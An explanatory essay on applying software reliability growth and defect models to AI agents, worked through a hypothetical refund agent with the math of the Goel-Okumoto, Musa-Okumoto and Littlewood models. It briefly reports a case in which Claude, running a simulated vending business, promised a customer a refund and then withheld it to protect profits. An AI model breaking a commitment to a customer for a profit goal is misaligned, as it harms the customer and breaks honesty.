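# Do software reliability growth models predict the failure rates of AI agents?

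## Faults, failures and failure rates in software and in AI agents

A software reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the failures developers have already found and fixed to forecast how often a program will fail. Researchers have published such models since the early 1970s, and engineers use them mainly to decide when a program has had enough testing. These growth models were designed for programs whose instructions people wrote. In an AI agent, a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools, such as looking up an order and then paying a refund, and nobody wrote the rules by which it chooses. Developers who want to release an agent still need to know how often it will fail in use, and reliability growth models are an obvious method to try.

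### Faults and failures

A failure occurs when a system does not deliver the service required of it. A fault is a defect that causes failures under certain inputs or conditions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out this distinction and defines an intermediate term, the error, which is a wrong internal state that a fault produces and that may never reach the user. A fault is dormant while it produces no error. The paper's definition of failure also includes cases where a system meets its specification but the specification does not adequately describe the system's purpose. These cases matter for agents because an agent's specification may be little more than a page of prose.

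Failures are more clearly defined than faults. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers identify a fault by the change that removes it, and that many different changes will remove the same failures. Two teams debugging the same program might well list different faults. Frankl and colleagues preferred to speak of a "failure region", the set of inputs on which a program fails and which some change fixes without breaking anything else. The word "fault" is still convenient, but a forecast based on the number of faults in a program relies on a count that two competent teams may dispute.

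### Why software that never wears out has a failure rate

Hardware fails partly because its components wear and break. Software has no such physical source of failure. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) calls it "pure design", and its failures result from human mistakes. A conventional program that contains a fault will fail every time the triggering circumstances recur exactly, and a program without faults will never fail. Newcomers therefore often ask why probability is relevant to software failures.

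Littlewood and Strigini (2000) argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software is deterministic only in the mechanism by which a fault turns into a failure. The sequence of failures a user sees is uncertain, because nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a fault (anyone who did could fix it) or which inputs will arrive next. A failure rate quantifies the uncertainty from both sources.

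Language models add a source of uncertainty that most conventional programs lack, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same input. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a testing guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% of the time on another. The probabilistic treatment can easily accommodate this variation, but it is harder to say how the variation affects the idea of a fault.

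### The refund agent

Take an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. Its trained model reads the customer's messages and selects the next action. Around the model sits a good deal else:

- a prompt, which contains the shop's refund policy and instructions on how to deal with customers;
- tools, which are functions that the model can call to verify an identity, look up an order, pay a refund or send a confirmation;
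- a memory, here a database of notes on earlier conversations with the same customer;
- checks, such as a rule that blocks any refund above $100 until an employee approves it;
- the code that passes the model's output to the tools and their results back to the model until the conversation closes.

The model is the learned component: its behaviour comes from training on data. The rest is the scaffold. Usage varies a little. Anthropic treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "scaffold" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. For reliability the wider sense is more useful, since it separates the parts that a programmer can inspect line by line from the part that a programmer cannot. (Memory straddles the border. Its code is ordinary,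 but the model may have written the notes.)

Suppose the agent fails in two ways. In the first, the payment service takes more than ten seconds to answer, and the payment tool treats the delay as a refusal and sends the request again. The original request went through, so the customer receives the money twice. The faulty retry is an ordinary software fault. It causes a failure whenever the payment service stalls, and a programmer can remove it by making the tool check for an existing payment before it retries.

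In the second failure, a customer returns one item from a discounted bundle. The model generates a message that the refund is on its way, but the conversation closes without any call to the payment tool. The code contains no errors, and on another run with the same customer messages, the payment goes out.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a similar case. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, agreed to refund an expired chocolate bar and then withheld the money because "every dollar matters". The agent had been told to make profits, so one could trace the failure to the model or to the prompt. The same is true of the refund agent. Its developers could retrain the model, reword the prompt, or add a check that keeps the conversation open until the promised payment appears in the ledger, and each repair would point to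 a different fault. Attributing the failure to the model is reasonable, because the code did what its programmers intended and the model's output was wrong, but it is partly a convention.

Some failures cannot be traced to a single component. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. Missing components can also cause failures. When an agent built on Claude struggled to run a small shop, Anthropic thought a lack of scaffolding was the likely cause and gave it better tools, including a system for customer records. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold.

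### From single failures to a rate

An oracle is the procedure for deciding which outcomes count as failures. For the refund agent, a sensible oracle compares the shop's payment ledger, after the conversation has closed, with what the refund policy grants. An oracle that checked only the conversation would miss both failures above, because the customer receives a proper message in each case.

Oracles can also mark a success as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a standard test, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure. The choice of oracle can change the measured failure rate even when the agent stays the same. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100, show empathy and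 finish within ten turns. A shop that counts both curt replies and wrong payments as failures will record a higher failure rate than one that counts only wrong payments.

A failure rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use over which one counts failures. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, measured it in processor time, reasoning that software can fail only when it runs. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. Reports of agent failures often leave exposure out. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of a vending simulation, but this is not a rate without the number of refunds that customers were due. For the refund agent, the natural unit of exposure is the task, meaning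 one request from the customer's first message to the close of the conversation. The failure rate is then the probability that a task fails.

That probability depends on which tasks arrive. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the tasks and conditions that a system meets in use. Write *Q*(*t*) for the probability that the next task is of kind *t*, and *f*(*t*) for the probability that the agent fails on a task of that kind. The failure probability per task is the sum over all kinds:

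*p* = Σ *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*)

Frankl and colleagues use this formula for conventional programs, as does Zhao (2026) in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. In the simplest version, each *t* is a single input and *f*(*t*) is either 0 or 1, so *p* is the share of use that falls on failing inputs. With a language model, *f*(*t*) can take any value from 0 to 1. Invented figures for the refund agent illustrate the sum.

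| Kind of task | Share of use, *Q* | Failure probability, *f* | Contribution to *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole order returned | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Late or damaged delivery | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Part of a discounted bundle returned | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| Any request during which the payment service stalls | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| All tasks | 1.00 | | 0.020 |

The agent fails on 2% of tasks. Half of those failures come from stalled payments, which affect 1% of tasks. If tasks are independent draws from the profile, the chance of completing *N* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the failure rate. For 100 tasks, this is about 13%. The same agent would fail on about 1% of tasks in a shop whose payment service never stalled, so the failure rate depends on where the agent is used, as well as on its users' habits.

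In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The refund agent fails in both ways. It fails on stalled payments every time, so a developer can reproduce those failures, but a failure on a bundle return may not recur when the developer runs the task again.

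An agent's failure rate changes during development as programmers find and fix faults, and the rate at a given moment is called the failure intensity. If μ(τ) is the expected number of failures after exposure τ, the failure intensity is the slope of that curve, λ(τ) = dμ/dτ. In a worked example from Musa and Ackerman, testers saw 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, an average of roughly 9 an hour. On their fitted curve, the intensity fell from about 13 an hour at the start of testing to 0.85 at the end, so the average was about ten times the final rate.

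### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

People test software for two purposes that are easy to confuse. In debug testing, they look for failures so that they can remove the causes, and they favour inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random from the operational profile and see what fails. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and operational testing to the driving exam, in which the examiner wants to know how the candidate drives.

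Debug testing can be much better than operational testing at finding a fault. Suppose the developers of the refund agent build a suite with equal numbers of the four kinds of task in the table. Each test then hits a stalled payment with probability *d* = 0.25, compared with *q* = 0.01 in use. Frankl and colleagues show that, for a single failure region which testers repair as soon as they hit it, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* with debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* with operational testing. After 20 tests, the chance of having exposed the stalled-payment fault is about 99.7% with debug testing and 18% with operational testing.

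The same suite greatly overestimates the failure rate. With 50 tasks of each kind, about 55 of the 200 will fail, or more than 27%, though the agent fails on only 2% of tasks in use. Testing can also underestimate the rate. If the developers test against a simulated payment service that always answers promptly, and otherwise match the profile exactly, they will measure about 1%. Frankl and colleagues write that when testers select inputs in any way other than by the operational profile, the chance of meeting a failure region in testing "bears no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use.

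Counting faults does not help either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

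An assessor who knows how the suite's mix of tasks differs from the profile can partly correct for the difference by multiplying the proportion of failures within each kind of task by that kind's share of use, then adding the results. On average this recovers the 2%, provided that the tasks within each kind are typical of it. But fifty whole-order returns will most likely produce no failures, so the weighted estimate will probably miss that kind's failures, which make up a fifth of those in use. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of task that the suite leaves out. Debug testers tend to pick cases by hunch, which leaves no sampling probabilities to correct for. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is sensible debug testing, but the pass rate on such a suite is not an estimate of how often the agent will succeed for customers.

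Operational testing has its own difficulty, which is that repairs make the measured failure rate out of date. Suppose the developers draw tasks from the profile, check each against the ledger, measure a failure rate of 2%, and then repair the payment tool. The 2% describes the agent before the repair, which they no longer intend to release. Subtracting the stalled payments would give 1%, but this requires the table's values of *f*, which real developers don't know. Littlewood identifies two uncertainties in every repair. The fix may not work and may introduce a new fault, and even when it works, nobody knows what share of the failures it has removed.

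The developers could test the repaired agent as though it were new, running the full number of tasks again after each repair. A reliability growth model is meant to avoid most of that testing. It treats the successive versions as one history and extends the trend to estimate the residual failure rate, which is the failure rate of the version about to be released. The inventors of reliability growth models had corrected lines of code in mind, but some of the changes to an agent may be new prompts or retrained models. Can the failures found and fixed before release still predict the failure rate after it?

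## How reliability growth models turn past failures into a forecast

A reliability growth model combines a formula for the failure intensity, which has two or three unknown constants, with a procedure for estimating those constants from recorded failures. Once they are estimated, the formula gives the intensity now and at any later point in testing. The National Academies, which advise the US government, say developers of defence systems can use such models to plan tests, assess the reliability a system has reached, and check whether it is on course to meet its requirement.

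Suppose the refund agent's developers have dealt with the stalled payments and other obvious problems, and the agent now fails on about 5 of every 1,000 tasks. They continue to draw test tasks from the operational profile, check each outcome against the payment ledger, and repair the cause of each failure before the next task. From here on, *t* stands for the exposure since this testing began, in units of 1,000 tasks, and no longer for a kind of task. The intensity therefore starts at 5 failures per unit.

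### Equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda, whom Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, counts among the pioneers of the field, published their model in 1972. The program starts with *N* faults. Each one causes failures at the same rate φ, independently of the others, and programmers remove it as soon as it causes its first failure, without adding a new one. After *i* − 1 repairs, the intensity is

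λᵢ = φ(*N* − (*i* − 1))

With *N* = 100 and φ = 0.05, the refund agent starts at an intensity of 5 failures per 1,000 tasks. Each repair lowers the intensity by 0.05, so it falls to 2 after sixty repairs. The intensity stays constant between failures, so the wait for the next failure has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λᵢ. That mean is 200 tasks at the start, 500 after sixty repairs, and 20,000 when only one fault remains.

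Refund tasks arrive one by one, so using the exponential distribution, which is continuous, needs some justification. Miller (1985) provides it in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a report for NASA that derives most of the models in this section from the failure rates of individual faults. A fault with φ = 0.05 per 1,000 tasks causes a failure on one task in 20,000. If tasks arrive independently, the number of tasks until the first failure has a geometric distribution, like the number of throws until a die shows a six. When the probability of failure is this small, the exponential distribution is a good approximation to the geometric.

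The chance that such a fault has stayed hidden up to exposure *t* is e^(−φ*t*), so testers should expect to have found *N*(1 − e^(−φ*t*)) faults by then. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, arrived at the same curve by treating failures as a Poisson process. In a Poisson process, events occur one at a time, and the number in one stretch of exposure is independent of the number in any other. Its simplest form has a constant rate. Debugging ought to lower the rate, so Goel and Okumoto used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the rate λ(*t*) can change as exposure accumulates. The expected number of failures by *t*, written *m*(*t*), defines the whole process. Its slope is the intensity, and the probability of exactly *n* failures by *t* is

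*m*(*t*)^*n* × e^(−*m*(*t*)) / *n*!

To find *m*(*t*), write *a* for the expected number of faults at the start and *b* for the rate at which each one comes to light. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, goes through the steps. Over a short stretch Δ*t*, the expected number of new failures is proportional to the number of faults still undetected:

*m*(*t* + Δ*t*) − *m*(*t*) ≈ *b*(*a* − *m*(*t*))Δ*t*

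Dividing by Δ*t* and letting it shrink gives *m*′(*t*) = *b*(*a* − *m*(*t*)). The undetected faults, *a* − *m*(*t*), therefore diminish in proportion to their own number. They start at *a*, so they must follow *a*e^(−*bt*), and

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), λ(*t*) = *ab*e^(−*bt*)

The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes a fixed number of faults, and its failure intensity drops at each repair. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a*, and the intensity falls smoothly. Miller proves that a single debugging history is not enough to tell the two models apart. Given the number of failures by some point, both imply the same distribution for the exposures at which they occurred, and we can't tell from one total whether the number of faults was fixed or random. Most projects debug a program only once, so the choice between the models is largely a matter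 of convenience.

### Faults of unequal size

It is hard to believe that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate. The IBM data in the previous section included some faults that each caused a failure once in thousands of years of use and others that users met far more often. In *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, Littlewood (1981) objected to the assumption because the faults that contribute most to the failure rate tend to be found first, so early repairs should lower it more than later ones.

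A simple way to give early repairs more weight is to let each one lower the intensity by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount. Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, did this with a nonhomogeneous Poisson process whose intensity declines exponentially with the expected number of failures so far:

λ = λ₀e^(−θ*m*)

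Here λ₀ is the intensity at the start and θ is roughly the proportion by which each failure, with its repair, reduces the intensity. Since λ is the slope of *m*, this is a differential equation, d*m*/d*t* = λ₀e^(−θ*m*). Moving the terms in *m* to one side gives e^(θ*m*) d*m* = λ₀ d*t*, and integrating from zero gives (e^(θ*m*) − 1)/θ = λ₀*t*. Solving for *m*,

*m*(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*), λ(*t*) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θ*t*)

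In the Musa-Okumoto model with λ₀ = 5 and θ = 0.01718, the first repair to the refund agent lowers the failure intensity by about 0.085 and the sixtieth by about 0.03. In the Goel-Okumoto model with *b* = 0.05, each expected failure lowers it by 0.05. The Musa-Okumoto curve is logarithmic and has no upper limit, so it predicts more failures, at ever longer intervals, however long testing goes on.

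Littlewood's own model starts from the faults. Let the rate φ of each fault be a draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers with a shape α and a second constant β. Its density is β^α φ^(α−1) e^(−βφ)/Γ(α), where Γ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial), and its mean is α/β. A fault with rate φ is still in the program at *t* with probability e^(−φ*t*), and while it is there it adds φ to the intensity. On average, then, it adds φe^(−φ*t*). To get the expected contribution of a fault whose rate is unknown, average this over the gamma distribution:

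∫ φe^(−φ*t*) × β^α φ^(α−1) e^(−βφ)/Γ(α) dφ = (β^α/Γ(α)) ∫ φ^α e^(−(β+*t*)φ) dφ

The integral on the right, from zero to infinity, is a standard one and equals Γ(α+1)/(β+*t*)^(α+1). Because Γ(α+1) = αΓ(α), the gamma functions cancel. Multiplying by the number of faults gives the Littlewood intensity:

λ(*t*) = *N*αβ^α/(β+*t*)^(α+1)

This is the product of *N*(β/(β+*t*))^α, the expected number of faults left, and α/(β+*t*), their average rate. Both fall over time. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, only the number of faults falls, because the remaining faults have the same rate as those already removed. The Littlewood intensity therefore falls even between failures. If 3,000 refund tasks pass without a failure, nobody has repaired anything, but the remaining faults probably have lower rates than the developers previously had reason to think.

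The shape α controls how unequal the faults are. Miller shows what happens at the extremes. Let α grow while the average rate α/β stays fixed at φ. The gamma distribution narrows to a single value and the intensity becomes *N*φe^(−φ*t*), which is Goel-Okumoto again. Now let α shrink towards zero while *N* grows, so that *N*α keeps a fixed value *c*. Then β^α tends to 1, (β+*t*)^(α+1) tends to β+*t*, and all that remains is

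λ(*t*) = *c*/(β+*t*)

This is the Musa-Okumoto intensity, with *c* = 1/θ and β = 1/(λ₀θ). For the refund agent, *c* is 58.2 and β is 11.6. The logarithmic curve thus describes a program with infinitely many faults, nearly all of which will hardly ever cause a failure. Miller points out that we can't tell from a finite record whether the number of faults is finite, because a Littlewood model with α close to zero produces almost the same data. He suggests treating the whole family as one model and calling it J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C, after the initials of its inventors.

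The D and C are Duane and Crow. Duane proposed a power law for hardware in 1964, and Crow later made it a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which engineers also apply to software:

*m*(*t*) = *At*^*k*, λ(*t*) = *Akt*^(*k*−1)

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the cumulative failures follow a straight line of slope *k*. If *k* = 1, the failure intensity is constant, which *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a page on the engineering reference site ReliaWiki, describes as no reliability growth. If *k* is below 1, the intensity falls and reliability improves. With *k* = 0.5, for example, each doubling of exposure cuts the intensity by 29%.

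The power law also follows from how failure rates are distributed across faults. R. W. Phillips of IBM observed that the number of faults with a given rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. If the density of faults with rate φ is proportional to φ^(−*k*−1), with *k* between 0 and 1, then the expected number found by time *t* is proportional to ∫(1 − e^(−φ*t*))φ^(−*k*−1) dφ. Substituting *u* = φ*t* turns this into *t*^*k* times an integral that does not contain *t*. As *k* approaches 1, faults with very low rates become so numerous that removing the ones testers find barely changes the overall failure rate. The power law's intensity is infinite at *t* = 0, but replacing *t* with β + *t* makes it finite. Miller interprets β as debugging done before counting began.

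Miller cites experiments in which Nagel debugged the same programs from the beginning 50 times, which made it possible to estimate the rate of each fault. The rates fell roughly geometrically, each a constant fraction of the one before. The smaller faults in a Musa-Okumoto model follow about the same pattern, so Miller expected the model to do well often. But the constants differed clearly between programmers, so a team could not simply borrow them from another project.

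### Uncertain repairs

All the models so far take it for granted that a repair works. Goel and Okumoto also devised a version of the Jelinski-Moranda model for imperfect debugging, which Tian (2023), in *SRE.3*, a set of university lecture notes, includes among the standard models. If each repair succeeds with probability *p*, the intensity after *i* − 1 repairs is

λᵢ = φ(*N* − *p*(*i* − 1))

With *p* = 0.9, sixty repairs bring the refund agent to 2.3 failures per unit instead of 2. The agent improves more slowly, but a repair still can't make it worse.

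In the Littlewood-Verrall model it can. The wait before the *i*th failure is exponential with rate λᵢ, as before, but λᵢ is itself a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and second constant ψ(*i*). The average rate is α/ψ(*i*). If ψ(*i*) increases with *i*, the rate tends to fall from one repair to the next, though any particular repair may raise it. Tian gives two common choices, ψ(*i*) = β₀ + β₁*i* and ψ(*i*) = β₀ + β₁*i*². Averaging e^(−λᵢ*x*) over the gamma distribution gives the chance that the agent survives a further exposure *x*:

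P(no failure during *x*) = (ψ(*i*)/(ψ(*i*) + *x*))^α

The model contains no count of faults. It describes programmers who generally improve a program and sometimes damage it.

Suppose α = 2 and ψ(*i*) = 0.4 + 0.01*i*. Around the sixtieth failure, the average rate is 2 per unit, the same as in the Jelinski-Moranda example after sixty repairs. The true rate may be well above or below this average. Because it may be well below, the probability that the next 1,000 tasks pass without a failure is 25%, compared with 14% in the Jelinski-Moranda model. Successive rates are separate draws, so the next repair has a nearly even chance of increasing the rate. After sixty more repairs, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the rate is higher than it was at the sixtieth failure. A team that trusts its own repairs will find this far too pessimistic, although the long-run trend is still downwards.

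### Fitting the constants

The usual way to estimate the constants is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed record most probable. Suppose testers saw *n* failures, at exposures *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, in a test of total length *T*. The logarithm of the likelihood for a nonhomogeneous Poisson process is

*L* = Σ ln λ(*t*ᵢ) − *m*(*T*)

*Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (Can, Khmaladze and Laeven, 2026) uses a more general form that also covers models whose intensity depends on the failures so far. The sum is large when the curve is high at the points where failures happened. Subtracting *m*(*T*) penalises a curve that is high everywhere.

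For Goel-Okumoto, setting the derivatives of *L* to zero produces two equations:

*a* = *n*/(1 − e^(−*bT*)), *t̄* = 1/*b* − *T*/(e^(*bT*) − 1)

where *t̄* is the average of the exposures at which failures occurred. The whole record thus reduces to three numbers: how many failures there were, how long the test lasted, and how early the failures came on average. If the refund agent fails 63 times in 20,000 tasks and the average failure falls at task 8,360, the estimates are *b* = 0.05 and *a* = 100. An early average gives a large *b*. If the average falls at the midpoint of the test or later, the failures are not thinning out, and no positive *b* fits.

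Most of the other models need a numerical search to fit them. Testers who have only weekly or monthly totals often use least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the cumulative count. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) uses least squares because the public records gave the distance driven each month, not the distance at each disengagement.

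A fitted curve may still be the wrong shape. Can and colleagues fitted two models to 129 failures that a workstation at the Centre for Software Reliability had produced over 75 days. The Jelinski-Moranda model gave an estimate of 129.8 faults in total, so less than one was left, while Littlewood's model gave 144.2. All three of their statistical tests rejected Jelinski-Moranda, but only one rejected Littlewood. Even on the last day of the record, before any forecasting, the published estimates imply roughly one failure every twenty days under Jelinski-Moranda, which treats all faults as equal, and one every five days under Littlewood.

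### Two curves through the same failures

The problem gets worse when the curves are extended. The intensities below, in failures per 1,000 tasks, are for the refund agent and come from the Goel-Okumoto model with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.05 and the Musa-Okumoto model with λ₀ = 5 and θ = 0.01718.

| Tasks completed | Goel-Okumoto intensity | Goel-Okumoto failures so far | Musa-Okumoto intensity | Musa-Okumoto failures so far |
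| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 39 | 2.69 | 36 |
| 20,000 | 1.84 | 63 | 1.84 | 58 |
| 40,000 | 0.68 | 86 | 1.13 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 0.034 | 99 | 0.52 | 132 |

At 20,000 tasks the two curves have the same intensity, and their totals differ by five failures, which is less than the standard deviation of a Poisson count of that size (nearly eight). The timing of the failures doesn't distinguish the curves either, because both have 62% of their failures in the first half of the 20,000 tasks and an average failure at task 8,360. If Musa-Okumoto is the true model and the developers fit Goel-Okumoto to a typical record, they will get *b* = 0.05 and a total of about 92 faults, and see no sign that they fitted the wrong model.

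At 100,000 tasks, Goel-Okumoto predicts one failure in about 30,000 tasks and Musa-Okumoto one in about 1,900, a fifteenfold difference. If the shop wants no more than one failure in 2,000 tasks, it needs to run another 26,000 test tasks according to Goel-Okumoto, or another 85,000 according to Musa-Okumoto. For no more than one failure in 20,000, it needs 92,000 test tasks in total according to Goel-Okumoto, or over 1.1 million according to Musa-Okumoto.

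The forecasts differ because the models treat the faults that have not yet caused a failure differently. Under Goel-Okumoto, about 37 of these faults remain after 20,000 tasks, and each causes failures at the same rate as those already found. Under Musa-Okumoto, an unlimited number remain, with ever lower failure rates. A Littlewood model with α = 1, matched to the same two intensities, starts with about 154 faults and forecasts an intensity of 0.28 at 100,000 tasks, about halfway between the other two forecasts. The data from the 20,000 tasks contain very little information about which model describes the remaining faults correctly.

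Even if a team knew that the Goel-Okumoto model was correct, its long-range forecast would be poor. With 63 failures, chance typically shifts their average position by about 700 tasks in either direction. If the average fell at task 9,000, the team would estimate 139 faults and forecast 0.21 at 100,000 tasks. If it fell at task 7,700, the estimates would be 83 faults and 0.005. A modest difference due to chance can therefore change the forecast fortyfold, which is more than the gap between the two models. Chance and the choice of model both affect short-range forecasts much less. The section on the models' forecasting record covers how well they have done on real programs.

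### What the models assume

Tian's notes go through the general assumptions behind these models and their practical limits. Five matter most for the rest of the argument.

The Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto and Littlewood models assume that a program contains a finite number of faults when testing begins and that no more are added. The Musa-Okumoto and power law models allow an infinite number, but in Miller's derivation all of those faults are also present from the start, so neither model accounts for faults introduced later. The Littlewood-Verrall model does not count faults and can accommodate some new ones, provided that reliability still generally improves. Yim, who analysed seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users, argues that assuming a fixed total does not suit software that developers update daily or weekly, because they keep adding defects as well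 as removing them.

Reliability growth models usually assume that each repair happens at once, removes the fault and adds no new one. If a repair is delayed, the same fault can cause several failures, and testers will count it more than once unless they recognise the repeats. The imperfect-debugging model allows for repairs that have no effect, and the Littlewood-Verrall model allows for repairs that make the software worse. Tian also lists a model in which each repair lowers the failure intensity by a constant proportion, but only down to a constant floor, which could represent failures that no repair will remove.

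All of the models require testing to resemble use. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983), a report for the US Navy, defines reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified time "in a specified environment", and calls that environment a major assumption of many of the models. The test conditions also have to stay the same throughout the record. If the refund agent's developers began with whole-order returns and moved on to discounted bundles, the failure intensity would rise at the changeover even though the agent had not got worse, and a fitted curve would show the change of tasks as a change in the agent.

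Testers must also recognise every failure when it happens. Suppose that 10 of the agent's 100 equal faults cause failures that the ledger check does not catch. Nobody repairs them. The Goel-Okumoto curve, fitted to the other 90, forecasts an intensity of 0.03 at 100,000 tasks, whereas the true figure is about 0.53, because the 10 hidden faults go on contributing 0.5 indefinitely. No choice of curve can correct for this, as the missing failures are not in the data. The delayed S-shaped model relaxes a milder part of the assumption, the timing. It allows for the lag while developers analyse a failure, with

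*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − (1 + *bt*)e^(−*bt*))

Its failure intensity rises at first and then falls. Miller's results imply that this rise could not happen if each fault had a constant failure rate and programmers removed it the first time it caused a failure. A slow start in the failure record is therefore a sign of late reporting, testers getting better, or some other change in the testing.

Finally, failures must be independent of one another, and exposure must be measured properly. Faults can interact. For example, Miller reports that G. E. Migneault, at a NASA laboratory, saw programs with two faults fail more often than the two faults would have caused separately. The inflection S-shaped model covers a different kind of dependence, in which finding some faults exposes others. Inputs can also be related, and if their mix drifts or earlier events affect later inputs, the waiting times between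 failures are no longer exponential. Merkel measured exposure by distance because driverless cars were driven so irregularly early in testing that events per calendar day would not have behaved like a Poisson process. The refund agent's developers have the same reason to count tasks instead of days, since the agent would seem to improve in a quiet week even if nobody had repaired it.

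## What defect counts and defect density say about failure rates

A reliability growth model needs a record of failures, and the refund agent's developers had to run 20,000 tasks to get theirs. Defect models can often be used before anyone has run the program, because they estimate its number of faults from its size, how a team developed it, or what reviewers found. The result is usually a defect density, the number of known or predicted faults per thousand lines of code. Defect density alone doesn't determine the failure rate, because users run into some faults far more often than others.

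### How defect models count faults

The oldest defect models treat each line of code as another opportunity for a programmer to make a mistake. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, credit the first one to Akiyama, who in 1971 related the number of faults in a module (a separately written part of a program) to its length. For a module of *L* lines, Akiyama's formula is

*D* = 4.86 + 0.018*L*

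In 1977 Halstead predicted faults from a program's volume instead of its number of lines. A program with *S* operators and operands, *s* of them different, has a volume of *S* log₂ *s*, and Halstead predicted one fault for every 3,000 units of volume. In 1985 Gaffney went back to using lines and estimated the number of defects in a module of *L* lines as *D* = 4.2 + 0.0015*L*^(4/3). Under this formula, defect density, *D*/*L*, is lowest for modules of about 877 lines.

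Suppose the refund agent's scaffold has 2,000 lines. If it is a single module, Akiyama's formula predicts 41 faults and Gaffney's 42. If the developers split the same code into ten modules of 200 lines, the predictions rise to 85 and 60, because each formula adds a constant of four or five faults per module. The constant also makes the formulas predict more faults per line in short modules than in long ones. Some early data reproduced in *Optimal function length* (2023) show this pattern, with 16.0 errors per thousand lines in modules of up to 50 lines and 6.4 in modules of more than 200. But *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) lists studies that disagree with one another. One found the lowest density near 200 lines, another found no relation above 500 lines, and a third found no significant dependence on size.

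Size also says nothing about how carefully a team worked. Malaiya describes models that multiply a basic density by factors for the programming team, the maturity of its process, the structure of the program, changes in the requirements and the phase of testing. COQUALMO, which Chulani and Boehm added to a well-known model of software costs in the late 1990s, separates the faults that people introduce from those that they remove. It estimates the faults introduced in requirements, design and code from the program's size and from ratings of the project. It then multiplies each number by the proportion that survives automated analysis, peer review and testing. Suppose the refund agent's programmers introduce 30 coding faults per thousand lines. Automated analysis removes 10% of them, reviews remove half of the rest, and testing removes 60% of what is left. The remaining density is

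30 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.4

faults per thousand lines, or about 11 in the scaffold. If the team skipped the reviews, it would be left with about 22. The weak point is the percentages, which rely heavily on expert judgement.

Capture-recapture estimates the remaining faults from the code itself. Biologists use the method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In software, two reviewers search the same code independently. Say they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, of which *m* are the same. The first reviewer then found a fraction *m*/*n*₂ of the second reviewer's faults. If the first reviewer found the same fraction of all the faults, the total is

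*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If two reviewers of the scaffold each find 20 faults, 13 of them in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Together they have found 27, so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose the scaffold instead contained 20 obvious faults, each of which a reviewer had an 80% chance of spotting, and 40 subtle ones with a 10% chance. Each reviewer would still find 20 on average, about 13 of them in common, and the estimate would still be about 31 faults. But the scaffold would contain 60, and neither reviewer would have found about 33 of them. The Jelinski-Moranda model has much the same weakness, since it assumes that undiscovered faults resemble the ones that testers found easily.

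### Whether faults before release predict faults after it

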